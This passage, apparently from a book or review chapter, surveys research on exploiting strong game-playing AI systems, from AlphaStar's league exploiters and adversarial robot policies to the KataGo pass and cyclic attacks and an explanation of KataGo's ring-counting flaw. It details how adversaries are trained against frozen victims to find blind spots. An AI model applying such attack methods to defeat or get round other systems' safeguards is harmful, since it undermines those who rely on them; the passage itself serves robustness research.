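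A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, not play StarCraft well in general, so if it finds a strange attack that works, it can use that attack in every game. Positions that main agents almost never reach against one another then become common in training, and the main agents start to lose games through their mistakes in those positions. League exploiters look instead for strategies that no player in the league can handle. When either kind of exploiter returns to the imitation stage, it starts a new search from ordinary human play instead of refining its last strategy.

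Vinyals and colleagues tested each part of the design by leaving it out, in smaller experiments on one map with a single race. In a league of only main agents, these agents reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised their rating to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. A second measure, meant to capture how exploitable a league is, pits the best mixture of players from one population against the best mixture from another. The three leagues scored 6%, 35% and 62% on this measure. Adding exploiters improved ordinary strength, but it improved robustness much more.

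Another comparison shows how a rating can hide a weakness. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1519, close to the 1540 of a method that mixed self-play with games against past players. But the program trained by plain self-play was forgetting how to beat strategies it no longer faced. Its win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixed method.

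During the main run, the main exploiters became less and less successful, and the main agents did better against a separate set of opponents not used in their training. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs of growing robustness. But both could also occur if these particular exploiters could not reach the remaining weaknesses, and there are reasons to think that they could not reach some of them.

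Every exploiter started from imitation of human play, and the training penalised agents for moving far from it. DeepMind had little choice, because a version that learned without human data reached a rating of only 149, below the game's easiest built-in bot. A StarCraft game involves thousands of actions, and the reward for winning comes at the end. An agent that fights well with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, so random experiments rarely lead to a new strategy that works. The exploiters could therefore find human strategies and variations on them, but probably not a long plan that no human uses and that fails unless every stage is right. The time limit also reset main exploiters to their starting point whether or not they had succeeded, which cut off any attack that took longer to learn. The separate test opponents had also learned to follow human strategies, so they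 couldn't reveal a weakness to such attacks either.

Later work supports this reading. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave exploiters specific goals and found them much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's original exploiters.

AlphaStar's games against humans did not directly measure how exploitable it would be if people played it repeatedly, as Vinyals and colleagues state. The final agents earned ratings above 99.8% of ranked players on the game's online service. But they played under anonymous accounts, against whichever opponents the service chose, so nobody could study them and come back with a plan. The researchers had to stop an earlier round after 50 games because the anonymity had broken down.

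### The spinning-top hypothesis

A sufficiently strong program would need little of this machinery if strategies at the top of a game rarely beat one another in cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the games people enjoy have this property. They pictured a game as a spinning top, in which height stands for strength and width for non-transitivity, the extent to which strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another. It narrows again towards the top, where skill matters more than style.

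They argue that people like games in which practice brings steady improvement and many styles are viable. The steady improvement gives the shape its height, and the variety of styles gives it its width. As players improve, they learn to cope with more styles, so differences in style decide fewer games.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be very wide. Suppose that each player can transmit n bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Then there can be 2<sup>n</sup> strategies that each encode an identification number in their opening moves. Each strategy reads its opponent's number, looks up in a shared table which of them should win, and plays to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. In noughts and crosses n is 5.58, enough for any pattern among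 47 strategies. In Go n is at least 1,000, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies.

A strategy that loses on purpose when a table tells it to is a poor player, so Czarnecki and colleagues place such strategies in the middle of the spinning top. Their proof doesn't establish that the upper part is narrow, so they rely on experiments that use a procedure called Nash clustering. The procedure takes a set of strategies and their results against one another, finds the mixture that forms a Nash equilibrium, and puts every strategy in that mixture into the first cluster. It then removes those strategies and repeats with the rest. For rock, paper, scissors and a fourth move that loses to all three, the first cluster has three members and the second has one. A large cluster means there is a lot of non-transitivity at that level.

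For most of the games they examined, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on a three-by-three board, they generated about 1,000 players from two standard search methods. They varied how far each player looked ahead and the random numbers it used, and added some players that tried to lose. For StarCraft they used AlphaStar's league. The real games showed the expected shape, with the largest clusters at middling strength. Blotto, which theorists study but few people play, did not show this shape.

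Two later studies found the shape in human games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used games from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) used more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In the xiangqi data, non-transitivity was greatest at middling ratings and declined above and below them.

The hypothesis also implies that a learner that must beat a whole population will keep improving if the population covers all the styles at its current level. In simulations on their sampled games, Czarnecki and colleagues found that small populations kept cycling through strategies, while populations above a critical size nearly always converged on the strongest ones. Since there are fewer styles at higher levels of skill, a program that starts out strong should need fewer opponents, and perhaps only itself.

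If the theory is right, players much weaker than a champion should rarely be able to exploit it. In the theory's simplest version, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. The cycle that Wang and colleagues later found among KataGo, its adversary and human amateurs would therefore put all three in the same layer. A layer at the champion's level that is wide enough to include amateurs is hard to reconcile with the narrow top the theory describes.

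Nash clustering guarantees only the weaker claim that the best mixture from one cluster does at least as well as the best mixture from any later cluster. If rock, paper, scissors had a fourth move that beat rock but lost to paper and scissors, that move would belong to the second cluster. A player who mixed the three original moves equally would beat it on average, but a player who always chose rock would lose to it every time. A trained program is a single policy, so it can belong to the strongest cluster and still lose to an opponent from a later one.

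The experiments were also unlikely to reveal such opponents because, apart from AlphaStar's exploiters, none of the sampled players had trained against a particular rival. Most people who play chess or xiangqi online are trying to beat whoever they meet, and the two studies of human games group them by rating. The evidence for a narrow top therefore comes mostly from games between skilled players.

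Czarnecki and colleagues saw part of the problem when they pointed out that a program trained to beat a given set of opponents may do so with a strategy that is very weak in other respects. They cite AlphaStar's exploiters and the exploits that humans found in OpenAI Five, and suggest that non-transitivity may cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for people.

### Adversaries against simulated robots

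Gleave, Dennis and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had already tested what happens when an opponent trains only against one fixed program. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) used four games between simulated robots. In one, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Another is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper. The other two are sumo contests, one between humanoid robots and one between four-legged "ants". Each robot senses its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

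The victims came from earlier research by another group, which had trained them through self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. That training took between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it. The adversary could play the victim without limit but had no access to its network. Because the victim never changed, it was in effect part of the environment, so they could use a standard reinforcement learning method to look for a best response. The adversary was rewarded for winning and penalized for losing or drawing. Its training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victim's, and ran for about eight hours on four processor cores.

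In the running game, an ordinary blocker trained through self-play stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversarial blocker stopped the runner in 86% of games without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground and lay contorted, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper in the penalty game never stood up either.

In humanoid sumo, a robot that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponent did.

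Gleave and colleagues then tested whether the adversary won because of what the runner saw. They gave a copy of the runner a fixed, ordinary reading in place of the adversary's real posture, so it could not see its opponent.

| Blocker's win rate | Runner that sees the blocker | Blind runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

Blinding the runner made it do worse against an ordinary blocker. Against the adversary, the sighted runner nearly always lost, while the blinded one won 99% of games. The adversary was therefore not physically blocking the way, and a sound runner could have gone past it. The sighted and blinded runners also cannot be ranked by strength, since each does better than the other against one of the blockers.

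Most of the victims, including the runner, could cope with unfamiliar behaviour in general. To beat them reliably, an opponent had to find the particular strange behaviour that led to a mistake. Gleave and colleagues tested this with one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. These won less than 1% of the time in the running game and in sumo. In the penalty game they won 30% to 50% of the time, which was still less often than the adversaries.

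The victims' networks responded abnormally to the adversaries. Gleave and colleagues recorded each network's internal activity during games against an ordinary opponent and built a statistical model of normal activity. Under this model, activity was least probable in games against the adversary and only slightly more probable in games against the random opponent. Errors can thus persist in off-path positions, but the adversary still has to search for them.

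Adversaries also seem to do better when they control more of the victim's input. They did far worse in ant sumo, where the victim receives 15 numbers describing its opponent's body, than in humanoid sumo, where it receives 24. The comparison covers only two kinds of body, which also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall over.

The most direct fix is to train the victim against the adversary. For the runner, this cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a runner that trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against both opponents, it kept most of that skill, although the ordinary blocker won 57% of games, nine percentage points more than before.

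Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the repaired runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They also lay on the ground, but they tripped the runner. The team found this somewhat encouraging, because the new adversaries had to use physical contact instead of confusion. They thought training against a growing and varied pool of opponents might work better, which researchers later tried in Go.

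The results show that long self-play had not brought these victims to a Nash equilibrium, since no opponent could have gained so much against an equilibrium policy. They are weaker evidence about champion programs, because the robots were far clumsier than humans and the networks that controlled the runner were small. A slightly wrong movement can also make a walking robot fall, whereas a Go program goes wrong only if it picks a losing move from a few hundred distinct ones.

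### Approximate best responses in poker and Go

Poker researchers had long measured exploitability directly. In one two-player form of Texas hold 'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, they could compute the exact best response to a program. In larger games they could only approximate it, using methods that relied on special knowledge of poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) replaced these with a general method and applied it to Go.

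The exploiter learns much as AlphaZero does, with a network and a tree search. But AlphaZero's search models the opponent as a copy of AlphaZero, while the exploiter's search uses the victim's own policy for the victim's turns. The exploiter can therefore search for lines of play that are unsound in general but work because this victim will answer them badly.

Timbers and colleagues first tested their method on several small games where they knew the right answer. Against programs close to equilibrium, the exploiter found between about 95% and 99.9% of the true exploitability. In large games the method gives only lower bounds, and an older poker result shows how loose such bounds can be. Researchers had used a simpler exploiter to test Slumbot, a strong program for hold 'em with unrestricted bets. The exploiter won 522 or 763 thousandths of a "big blind" (the larger of the two compulsory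 bets) per hand, depending on which bets it could make. When it could only check or call in the first two rounds of betting, it won about 4,000. A perfect best response can't gain from losing options, so the earlier search must have missed most of the weakness. A player who folds every hand loses 750. The new method won 1,259 when, in every round, it could fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything.

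For Go, Timbers and colleagues trained two AlphaZero-style victims that differed in how they learned to estimate the chance of winning. *Approximate exploitability*, the longer version of the same paper, reports that the victims' training used 4,000 specialised chips to generate self-play games. The exploiter used about 128 chips of a newer type for its games. Its search modelled the victim as playing straight from the network, although the real victim used 800 visits per move. This slight inaccuracy should make the results an underestimate of how exploitable the victims were.

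Timbers and colleagues first trained the exploiter directly against the full-strength victims, and it won about 20% of its games against one and 40% against the other. Neither result demonstrates exploitability in the strict sense, since a best response should win at least half. They then used a curriculum, starting the exploiter against a victim with a single visit per move and raising the number of visits in stages to 800. After this training, the exploiter won around 90% of its games. Wang and colleagues read the paper's training curves more closely and put the win rate at 90% against a victim without search and 65% against one with 800 visits. By their reading, exploitability was at least 40 percentage points without search and at least 15 with it.

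Changing the order of training thus made the same attack succeed where it had failed. If Timbers and colleagues had stopped after the first attempt, the victims would have looked safe. A failed search for an exploit is weak evidence that none exists, especially in a game as large as Go, where an untrained adversary loses almost every game to a strong victim and so has few wins to learn from.

The stronger of the two victims beat the other in about 77% of their games, a gap of 207 Elo points, but it lost 40% of its games to the exploiter, while the weaker one lost 20%. A developer who chose between them by playing them against each other would have picked the one that was easier to exploit. This shows that the stronger of two strong Go programs can be the more exploitable one. It doesn't show that strength generally makes a program more exploitable, because the figures come from a single pair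 of programs and from training without the curriculum.

### Whether stronger victims would be safer

In early 2022 it was still plausible that these victims were exploitable only because they weren't strong enough. The robots were below human level, and the Dota bot had gone from struggling against a semi-professional to beating champions in about a month. AlphaStar's main exploiters won less often as the main agents improved. The Go exploiter lost much of its advantage when the victim used search, and the spinning-top hypothesis gave a reason to expect such weaknesses to fade as players neared the highest level of skill.

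The opposing argument was that getting better at ordinary play doesn't necessarily correct errors in positions that ordinary play doesn't reach, and a few results supported this. AlphaStar's self-play version got worse at beating old opponents while its rating stayed high, and of the two agents that Timbers and colleagues attacked, the stronger was easier to exploit.

The Go exploiter came closest to settling the question. Wang and colleagues estimate that its victim, with 800 visits, played at least as well as a professional in the world's top 200 and may have been superhuman. But a 65% win rate isn't enough by itself to show whether the exploiter had found a particular flaw or was simply better at Go. A convincing test needed a victim that used a large search and was indisputably stronger than any human, and an adversary that could beat it but lost to ordinary amateurs.

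## 2022 to 2023: a weak program beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues ran such a test on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and because its developers publish networks from every stage of its training, which lets an adversary practise on weak versions first. Their first adversary exploited how computers score a game, and it stopped working once KataGo looked a few moves ahead. Their next adversary captured large groups of stones and won most of its games even when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

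### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training cycle, mainly by having the adversary play a KataGo network whose weights never change instead of playing itself. They call this victim-play. The researchers could feed any position to the victim's network and read its output, but they did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

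The adversary's network starts with random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have broken the rule about access, and Wang and colleagues also thought a fresh start would encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo. The network is small, and evaluating a position with it takes about 2% of the computation the strongest victim's network needs. It learns only from positions in which the adversary is to move, because also learning from the victim's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

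The search was also changed so that the adversary, like the exploiter that Timbers and colleagues built, uses its victim's network to predict the victim's replies. On its own turns in the search tree, the adversary chooses moves with the same kind of formula that KataGo uses. On KataGo's turns, it picks a reply at random, weighted by the probabilities from KataGo's network.

Suppose a trap wins unless KataGo makes one particular defensive move, and KataGo's network gives that move a probability of 2%. A search that assumed sound replies would score the trap as a loss, or −1. The adversary's search runs into the defence only about once in 50 tries, so it scores the trap at about

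0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96,

which is close to a certain win.

These predictions are exact only if KataGo plays without search. A victim that searches will sometimes find a defence its network rates as unlikely. Wang and colleagues also built a version of the adversary that runs a full KataGo search for every simulated reply, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits the victim uses. They relied mainly on the version that needs less computation.

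The adversary hardly ever wins early in training, so the researchers also train it to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end of the game, as KataGo does in its own training. This lets the adversary learn from games it loses. It also plays a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's account for a wider audience, points out that self-play provides a curriculum automatically. The researchers had to build one because their victim was frozen.

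The curriculum for the main attack had 28 stages. It began with a small, early KataGo network playing without search and went through ten later networks, ending with the strongest. The researchers then raised the victim's visits, roughly doubling them each time, up to 131,072 per move. The adversary moved to the next stage when it won more than half its games in stages without search, or more than 75% in stages with search. Timbers and colleagues had varied only the number of visits.

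### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against networks that played without search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest of them. Its training would have taken about 20 days on a single V100, a processor often used to train neural networks. KataGo's training would have taken at least 15,881 days on the same processor, so the adversary's training used about 0.13% as much computation.

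*Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, describes how the adversary wins. The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board and scatters a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes first. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no opposing stones. KataGo's open areas therefore don't count, because they touch the scattered stones, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

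In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game and its winning margin at 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

Many Go players did not consider this a real defeat. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and under that custom KataGo would have won. The first post in *Ars Technica article about go* (2022), a Go forum thread, described the adversary's method as refusing to mark its stones as dead. A commenter in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a longer online discussion, argued that the result even reflected well on KataGo, because its developers had adapted the computer rules to suit human players and the program passed when a human would want it to.

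Tony Wang, the paper's first author, replied that KataGo had lost under rules it had trained on. Those rules automatically remove some dead stones, but only from territory that its owner would keep even if they passed for the rest of the game. KataGo's territory in these games didn't qualify. The network also receives the rules in force as input, so it had the information it needed. Wang and colleagues add that they had switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass as a human would. David Wu estimated that between a few percent and 20% of the training data used similar rules, depending on how closely the rules have to match.

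One commenter accepted most of this but doubted that KataGo had had the chance to learn the danger. Games in which a premature pass loses to a few scattered stones are probably rare in self-play. The commenter also doubted that the fault was worth fixing, because a network that learned to recognise such positions might play slightly worse elsewhere or irritate human opponents by refusing to pass.

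Wang's account of the rules is correct, and the commenter's explanation for the mistake is plausible. The network's estimate was badly wrong under the rules in force, probably because ordinary training games seldom reached such positions. The pass attack therefore exploits a real off-path error, but it is weak evidence about strong programs because very little search stops it. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15% of games with its usual search and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly. At 16 visits, it won only 8% even with exact simulation, and at 32 or more the attack no longer worked.

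Passing mistakes were also easy to find. An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, played without search and lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random. With four visits per move, it became much harder to beat.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo with a rule that forbids it from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch hardly affected KataGo's ordinary strength, since the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when both used 2,048 visits.

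But the patch introduced a new fault. Go has standoffs, known as seki, in which whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should leave the area alone. A program that isn't allowed to pass may have to move there. In one example, unpatched KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version played into the standoff and lost by 25.5. Another of the team's adversaries learned to set up this situation repeatedly, though it lost to unpatched KataGo. The researchers tested their next adversary against both versions to rule out a win of this kind.

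### The cyclic attack

Training against the patched victim went badly for a long time. One of the researchers recalled that the team had considered cancelling the run and let it continue only because some processors were idle. A few days later, the adversary's win rate rose sharply.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team who plays at amateur 6 dan, studied sample games from different points in the training to see what the adversary had learned. About 40% of the way through, it was beating the strongest network when it played without search, by attacking big groups that were short of liberties. It surrounded them with stones that KataGo could have captured on its next move, and KataGo failed to detect that its own group was about to run out of liberties. Only some of these groups formed rings, but from about halfway through the training, most of the groups the adversary attacked did. Near the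 end it learned to set traps in which KataGo's last chance to escape came several moves before the capture, and then began to beat opponents that used a lot of search.

The finished adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games won by the adversary | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Unpatched | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
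| 4,096 | Patched | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Unpatched | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Unpatched | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The adversary did slightly better against unpatched KataGo, so the patch can't explain its success. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most of its 50 games against ten million visits. With so few games, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. By comparison, ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits when it beat four top professionals.

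If each side played both colours equally often, the win rates imply that KataGo's exploitability was at least about 47 percentage points with 4,096 visits and at least about 22 with ten million. The figure for the victim that Timbers and colleagues attacked was 15.

The adversary did not win by looking further ahead than KataGo. In the games with search, it used far fewer visits, and using more than 600 did not help it. Results on smaller boards also suggest that the ring caused KataGo's losses. The adversary builds rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines, and it wins only on those boards.

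Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a V100, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version had reached a 94% win rate against the patched victim with 4,096 visits after about half that computation. The gap is wider in the number of games, with about one million for the adversary and 57 million for KataGo. Each game took much more computation towards the end of the curriculum, when the victim was using tens of thousands of visits per move.

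The adversary trained extensively against one opponent, using the equivalent of six years of work on a single processor, but its style of play shows that it didn't become a good Go player.

### One game, move by move

*Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, contains Pelrine's notes on a typical game. The patched KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, and a slightly earlier version of the adversary plays White with 600.

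White plays poor, unusual moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human with Black would also have a large advantage.

At move 20, White begins to build a small group in one quarter of the board. The space inside the group is two points by two, too small to divide into two eyes, so by any normal standard the group is dead. Elsewhere White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and leaves the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later. KataGo becomes so strong in the centre that it often doesn't answer White's moves there.

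At move 74, White begins to use the "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. Black's stones around them come to form a ring in the top left, and White closes in on it from outside over more than a hundred moves.

Until White plays move 189, Black can still save the ring and win by a huge margin. Several straightforward moves would save it, and Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might find one. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring can't escape. The game goes on for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

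KataGo's estimates give little warning in such games. It usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In another game on the same page, KataGo used 4,096 visits, and its estimate fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250. The estimate was back above 99% by move 254 and swung three more times before the adversary captured the ring at move 273.

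White's plan would usually fail against most opponents, because it gives away much of the board and then works only if Black overlooks the danger turn after turn. If an opponent had a 5% chance of saving the ring on each of 50 turns, the plan would succeed in about 8% of games (0.95<sup>50</sup>). A skilled player would have no reason to try it, especially after seeing Black's early lead.

### Why the adversary plays so badly

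Against people, the adversary ranks only around 17 kyu. Tony Wang was the novice on the team who beat it. *Human games*, also on the project's website, records that he beat the earlier pass adversary by far more, 253.5 and 314.5 points, on a board with only 361 intersections. The cyclic adversary also loses heavily to KataGo when its plan fails. In two of the games that *Cyclic attack* presents from the match against KataGo at ten million visits, it lost by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

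Wu, who created KataGo and is an experienced player, watched the adversary's games and offered an explanation. After reaching a winning position, the adversary often blunders in a way that would let KataGo escape, sometimes several times before it wins. KataGo doesn't take these chances because it still rates its ring as safe. Training therefore doesn't penalize these blunders, and the adversary never learns that they are mistakes.

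The adversary also makes errors that its training games never expose. In victim-play, the position after a blunder comes up often, but KataGo hardly ever plays the reply that punishes it, so the blunder is barely an error against KataGo. A human novice who sees that a group is in danger, however, will defend it.

Wu also thought that the adversary had memorised a way of building the ring that suited one opponent. Suppose one route to the ring fails against 10% of the replies that a strong program might choose. A second route fails against 30% of them, but KataGo chooses those replies only 1% of the time. Training against KataGo favours the second route, although it is worse against opponents in general.

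The pass adversary is a clear example of this specialisation. Early in its training, it won more than 90% of its games against an older KataGo network. As it trained further against the strongest network, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%.

Pelrine examined ten games that the cyclic adversary lost to KataGo. In four of them, the adversary could have captured KataGo's ring immediately or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and let KataGo save the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement. KataGo may have made those moves in response to the danger, but they also made sense as routine moves by a player with a large lead.

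The adversary missed some of the captures because it predicts KataGo's replies without search. If KataGo's network is unlikely to defend, the adversary treats the capture as not urgent, even though the real KataGo, which does search, may be about to find the defence. In a separate set of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the adversary lost nine, five of them after reaching a winning position. When the researchers had it simulate KataGo's search in the last winning position of each of those five games, it found the right move every time. The simulation needed between 10 and 100,000 visits, depending on the position.

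A different kind of mistake protected a much weaker version of KataGo. This small network, from the start of the curriculum, lost most of its games to the first tricks the adversary learned. But around 40% of the way through training, when the adversary was consistently beating the strongest network playing without search, it began to win less often against the small one. Pelrine attributes this to the many safe, defensive moves that the small network played when it was far ahead, even when it could have gained more points elsewhere. Some of these moves happened to rescue the group under attack. Human beginners defend similarly, because they can't tell when a defence is necessary.

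The early network doesn't seem to have been any better at detecting the threat, and it still lost some of these games. Pelrine's explanation is tentative because he looked at only five games against each opponent at each point in training, and because the adversary had by then moved on to later opponents and was no longer learning to beat this one. But the explanation fits what self-play rewards. Unnecessary defensive moves give up points in ordinary games, so a program gets stronger by learning to avoid them. In doing so, it may lose some accidental protection against attacks that ordinary opponents never make.

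### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against two other programs without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. At these settings, both programs usually beat KataGo with 128 visits, a level at which the researchers judge KataGo superhuman. The best human players almost never beat such programs, and an ordinary 17 kyu player would have no realistic chance.

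The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves in these games, even though its opponent was a different program. Its low win rates could therefore mean that the other programs judged rings better, or only that they didn't follow the lines of play the adversary had learned. Wu's tests favour the second explanation, because Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all misjudged positions with rings as badly as KataGo did.

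Pelrine's own games support the same conclusion. He learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096 visits, and he also beat Leela Zero and KataGo when they used 100,000 visits. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available to play on the KGS server. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

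In one win over KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had set up the inner group by move 36. By move 95, the best move for KataGo, playing Black, was to complete the ring, so its skill helped his plan. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when the stones could no longer escape.

Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and finally nine extra stones, and won each time. Lantz writes in *Go Lives* that the program FineArt wins about 90% of its games against professionals who start with two extra stones. A top professional with nine extra stones would win practically every game against any human or machine.

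Wu noticed that people are less reliable than the adversary at building the ring, because they haven't memorised one program's habits. But once they have a winning position, they usually close off every chance of escape, including those the program shows no sign of finding. Their methods also seem to Wu to carry over better from one program to another. Other players have used the attack to beat the Go programs FineArt, ELF OpenGo and Sai.

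A participant in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online debate about these games, objected to calling them human victories, because people were carrying out a strategy that an expensive training run had discovered. The history of the weakness supports the objection. Go players had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited it this way. Wu knew from earlier tests that programs of this type misjudged rings, but nobody knew that an opponent could reliably produce such rings. Pelrine is a strong player, but he succeeded because he knew about this flaw. KataGo's developers have since trained newer networks on positions with rings, although *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's home page, reports that new versions of the attack can still beat networks trained this way.

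### What the attack does to the spinning-top hypothesis

The spinning-top hypothesis implies that cycles should matter little among the strongest players, but the cycle that includes KataGo is enormous. On the Elo scale, a 97.3% win rate corresponds to a gap of

400 × log<sub>10</sub>(0.973 ÷ 0.027) ≈ 620 points.

Based only on its games against KataGo, the adversary's rating would be about 620 points above that of KataGo, which is already stronger than every human, but its games against the public place it at novice level.

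Nash clustering, the procedure that produced the evidence for a narrow top, depends heavily on whether the sample includes an opponent like the adversary. Suppose the sample contains only KataGo, Leela Zero and a human amateur who always loses to both programs but beats the adversary, and KataGo beats Leela Zero in 80% of games. These three players form a simple ranking, so each gets its own cluster, and the top is as narrow as possible.

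Adding the adversary creates a cycle among the three programs, because it beats KataGo 97.3% of the time and loses to Leela Zero 93.9% of the time. Subtracting each winner's loss rate from its win rate gives margins of 0.6 for KataGo over Leela Zero, 0.878 for Leela Zero over the adversary and 0.946 for the adversary over KataGo. In the equilibrium mixture for a cycle like this, each player's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. The shares are 36% for KataGo, 39% for Leela Zero and 25% for the adversary, so all three programs belong to the first cluster. The amateur would win only a quarter of its games against this mixture and drops to a later cluster.

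The procedure thus places a 17-kyu player above the amateurs who beat it. The calculation combines results from different search settings, and the 80% is assumed. But the adversary stays in the first cluster as long as KataGo wins more than half its games against Leela Zero.

The hypothesis may still be right about players who win by ordinary means. Go may also narrow at some level far above KataGo, because a perfect player could not be exploited at all. But the attack is evidence against Czarnecki and colleagues' suggestion that an already strong program may need no opponent except itself, because KataGo had trained almost entirely against itself and still lost to a novice.

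## 2022 to 2024: why KataGo misjudged rings of stones

Even after training on tens of millions of games, KataGo failed to detect when a large ring of its own stones was about to die. Early in 2023, David Wu suggested that its network had learned a way of counting liberties that works for nearly every group but fails for rings. Later experiments confirmed that the ring itself triggers the mistake. The same mistake also appeared in a network with a very different design, so KataGo's design, which Wu blamed, can't be the whole explanation.

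### Counting liberties by passing messages

KataGo's network is convolutional, a design widely used for recognising images. It has dozens of layers, each of which calculates new numbers for every point on the board from the previous layer's numbers at that point and the eight points around it. Information about a stone therefore spreads only one point per layer. Some parts of the network also combine information from the whole board, but these summaries don't easily show which stones are connected.

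Wu set out his hypothesis in the online debate *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He thinks training led the network to pass liberty counts from each stone to its connected neighbours. Suppose a stone in the middle of a row has one liberty of its own and receives a count of 3 from the stones to its east and 1 from those to its west. The network adds the stone's own liberty to each count, then passes 3 + 1 = 4 to the west and 1 + 1 = 2 to the east. The total at the stone is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which is correct for the whole group.

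The method works for any group that branches like a tree, because there is only one route along the stones from each liberty to any given stone. In a ring there are two routes, one in each direction, and a count can also go around the ring more than once.

In the small ring of sixteen black stones described earlier, suppose White has filled all but five of the twenty outside liberties, and take a black stone that touches none of those five. After 15 steps, the counts from all the other stones have reached this stone from both directions, so its total is 5 + 5 = 10. After 31 steps, each liberty has been counted twice from each direction, and the total is 20. If a white stone replaces another black stone that has no liberties, the ring becomes a chain and the same method gives the right answer, 5.

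White needed only five more moves to capture the ring, but a player who relied on the false count would think White needed twenty, and so would feel safe playing elsewhere.

To avoid the error, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted. Wu compares the error to a common programming mistake, which is to explore a set of connected points without keeping a list of those already visited. Code without the list is shorter and works on trees, but it goes wrong on loops. Counting the distinct empty points next to a group is the neater rule, but adding up contributions along the stones is easier to compute, and the two rules disagree only about large rings. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and training games contain many of them.

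### How rarely the two rules disagree

Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason arise in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simpler rule is good enough in the rest. In top professional tournaments and leagues, a notable case comes up only once every few years and usually makes the Go news.

KataGo's training games may still have included rings, since 0.1% of its 57 million games would be 57,000. But a better rule for judging rings could have reduced the training error only in those few games, and only while the ring's safety was in doubt.

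Self-play may also have hidden some evidence of the error. When the same network plays both sides and rates a ring as safe, the attacking side has little reason to try to capture it. The ring then survives to the end of the game, and the result appears to confirm the rating.

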